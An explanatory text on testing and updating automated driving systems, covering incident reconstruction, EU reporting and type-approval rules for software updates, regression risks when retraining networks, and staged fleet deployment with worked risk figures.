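Suppose an analyst finds a recording of late braking at a crossing. Engineers first separate the traffic situation from the conditions. They take the pedestrian's path and the vehicle's speed from the recording, calculate the sun's position and look up the rainfall. They then replay the sensor data to see whether the same software version repeats the mistake.

The next step is to rebuild the scene in a simulator or on a track and find the trigger by changing one factor at a time, as after a failure in a covering array. The engineers should then replace the recorded values with ranges, for example a sun elevation of 0 to 20 degrees and a pedestrian who steps out 15 to 60 m away. A correction tested only at the recorded sun elevation of 6 degrees may fail at 4 degrees.

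Meanwhile, the manufacturer can exclude the condition from the ODD, as Waymo did after the flood. This works only if the ODD monitor can detect the condition. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to exclude more, such as all driving on wet roads in the two hours before sunset.

The European Commission requires manufacturers to report within a month if they modify the system to address a significant new safety problem that involves an unreasonable risk. The report must describe any scenario the manufacturer had not anticipated. The authorities and the Commission receive the report, so they could use the scenario to test other manufacturers' vehicles, although the reporting rules do not oblige them to. Other vehicles may not have the same weakness, but glare over standing water would be inexpensive to add to everybody's tests.

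Under the EU's framework law, the manufacturer must also tell the approval authority about changes to the approved type, and the authority decides whether they require new tests. If so, it extends the approval or requires a new one. The certificate for an ADS records the software's identification and a separate approval number relating to the manufacturer's procedures for managing software updates. Those procedures include judging whether an update affects an approval, so the manufacturer decides first which changes the authority will examine.

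### What an update can break

A correction can create a new behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Suppose the engineers change the faulty program so that it keeps using the radar in glare even when it detects stray reflections from water. The vehicle now stops for pedestrians in low sun over standing water. It may also brake hard for a reflection when no pedestrian is there, and a car behind may run into it. Like the original fault, this one would appear only in a test that combines glare with standing water.

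In a conventional program, engineers can at least trace which functions use the changed lines. Retraining a neural network with more images of glare changes numbers throughout the network, so the vehicle's reaction to reflective clothing at night may change too. With an end-to-end system, engineers may not be able to safely assume that any part of the driving task is unaffected.

The total number of failures is a poor guide to an update's side effects. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 1,000 simulated tests and the new one fails 12. The update may have corrected 17 failures and introduced nine new ones. If all nine involve pedestrians with reflective strips, the manufacturer has replaced one context-dependent fault with another. Engineers should therefore run both versions through the same scenarios under the same conditions and examine every result that changed from a pass to a failure.

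The tests to repeat depend on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| One rule in conventional code | the failed scenario with its full ranges, all tests that use the rule, and the covering array |
| A retrained network | the whole simulated suite in every condition, plus new combinations that the developers did not use in training |
| A new sensor or camera setting | the same, after renewed validation of the sensor models, plus track tests in bad light and weather |
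| A wider ODD | all combinations that include the added conditions, and tests at the new boundary |

For every change, the technical service should repeat a few track tests and add some with its own combinations of conditions. The manufacturer can also run the new version silently in vehicles that the old version still controls. This shows where the two versions' decisions differ in real glare or fog, but not what would have happened if the new version had been driving.

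Frequent updates also limit what the fleet's record can show. If the manufacturer changes the software every month, each version accumulates about 300,000 hours in the fleet of 1,000 vehicles. A month without a fatality shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 100 times the Commission's indicative criterion. The manufacturer may count hours driven with earlier versions only if it can show that the update did not affect the behaviour in question.

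### Who meets the untested condition first?

With monitoring after approval, members of the public are present when the vehicle first encounters an untested condition. Passengers in an automated taxi have at least chosen to ride in it, but a pedestrian on a crossing has not agreed to take part, gains little from the taxi and may not know that it drives itself.

Defenders of this approach can reply that no finite test programme covers every condition, and that keeping a vehicle off the road also leads to avoidable deaths if it is safer than human drivers. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation, treats the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework and not as definitive validation of the technology. The practical answer is staged deployment, in which the manufacturer begins with a few vehicles, low speeds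 and good weather, and expands only when the data from each stage are satisfactory.

To calculate how much this helps in the example, suppose the manufacturer recognises the pattern after ten encounters and needs another 20 days to correct the fault, while the vehicles keep driving.

| Vehicles | Time until ten encounters | Further encounters in 20 days | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
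| 10 | 1,000 days | 0.2 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 days | 2 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 20 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 200 | 88% |

Staging prevents most of the encounters that would otherwise happen between discovery and correction. It does not reduce the risk in the ten encounters needed to discover the fault, which is about 10 per cent for a fleet of any size. To reduce that risk, the manufacturer has to recognise the pattern from fewer near misses, make the vehicles drive more slowly so that each encounter is less dangerous, or find the fault before approval.

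The smallest fleet also takes almost three years to encounter the condition ten times. If a manufacturer moves to the next stage after six months without a problem, its fleet may not have encountered the condition yet. The decision to expand should therefore depend on how many hours the fleet has driven in low sun, on wet roads and in both together, rather than on elapsed time or total distance.

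Staging is a good way to handle conditions that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but it doesn't justify leaving low sun on a wet road out of the approval tests, because a laboratory can test that on an outdoor track.
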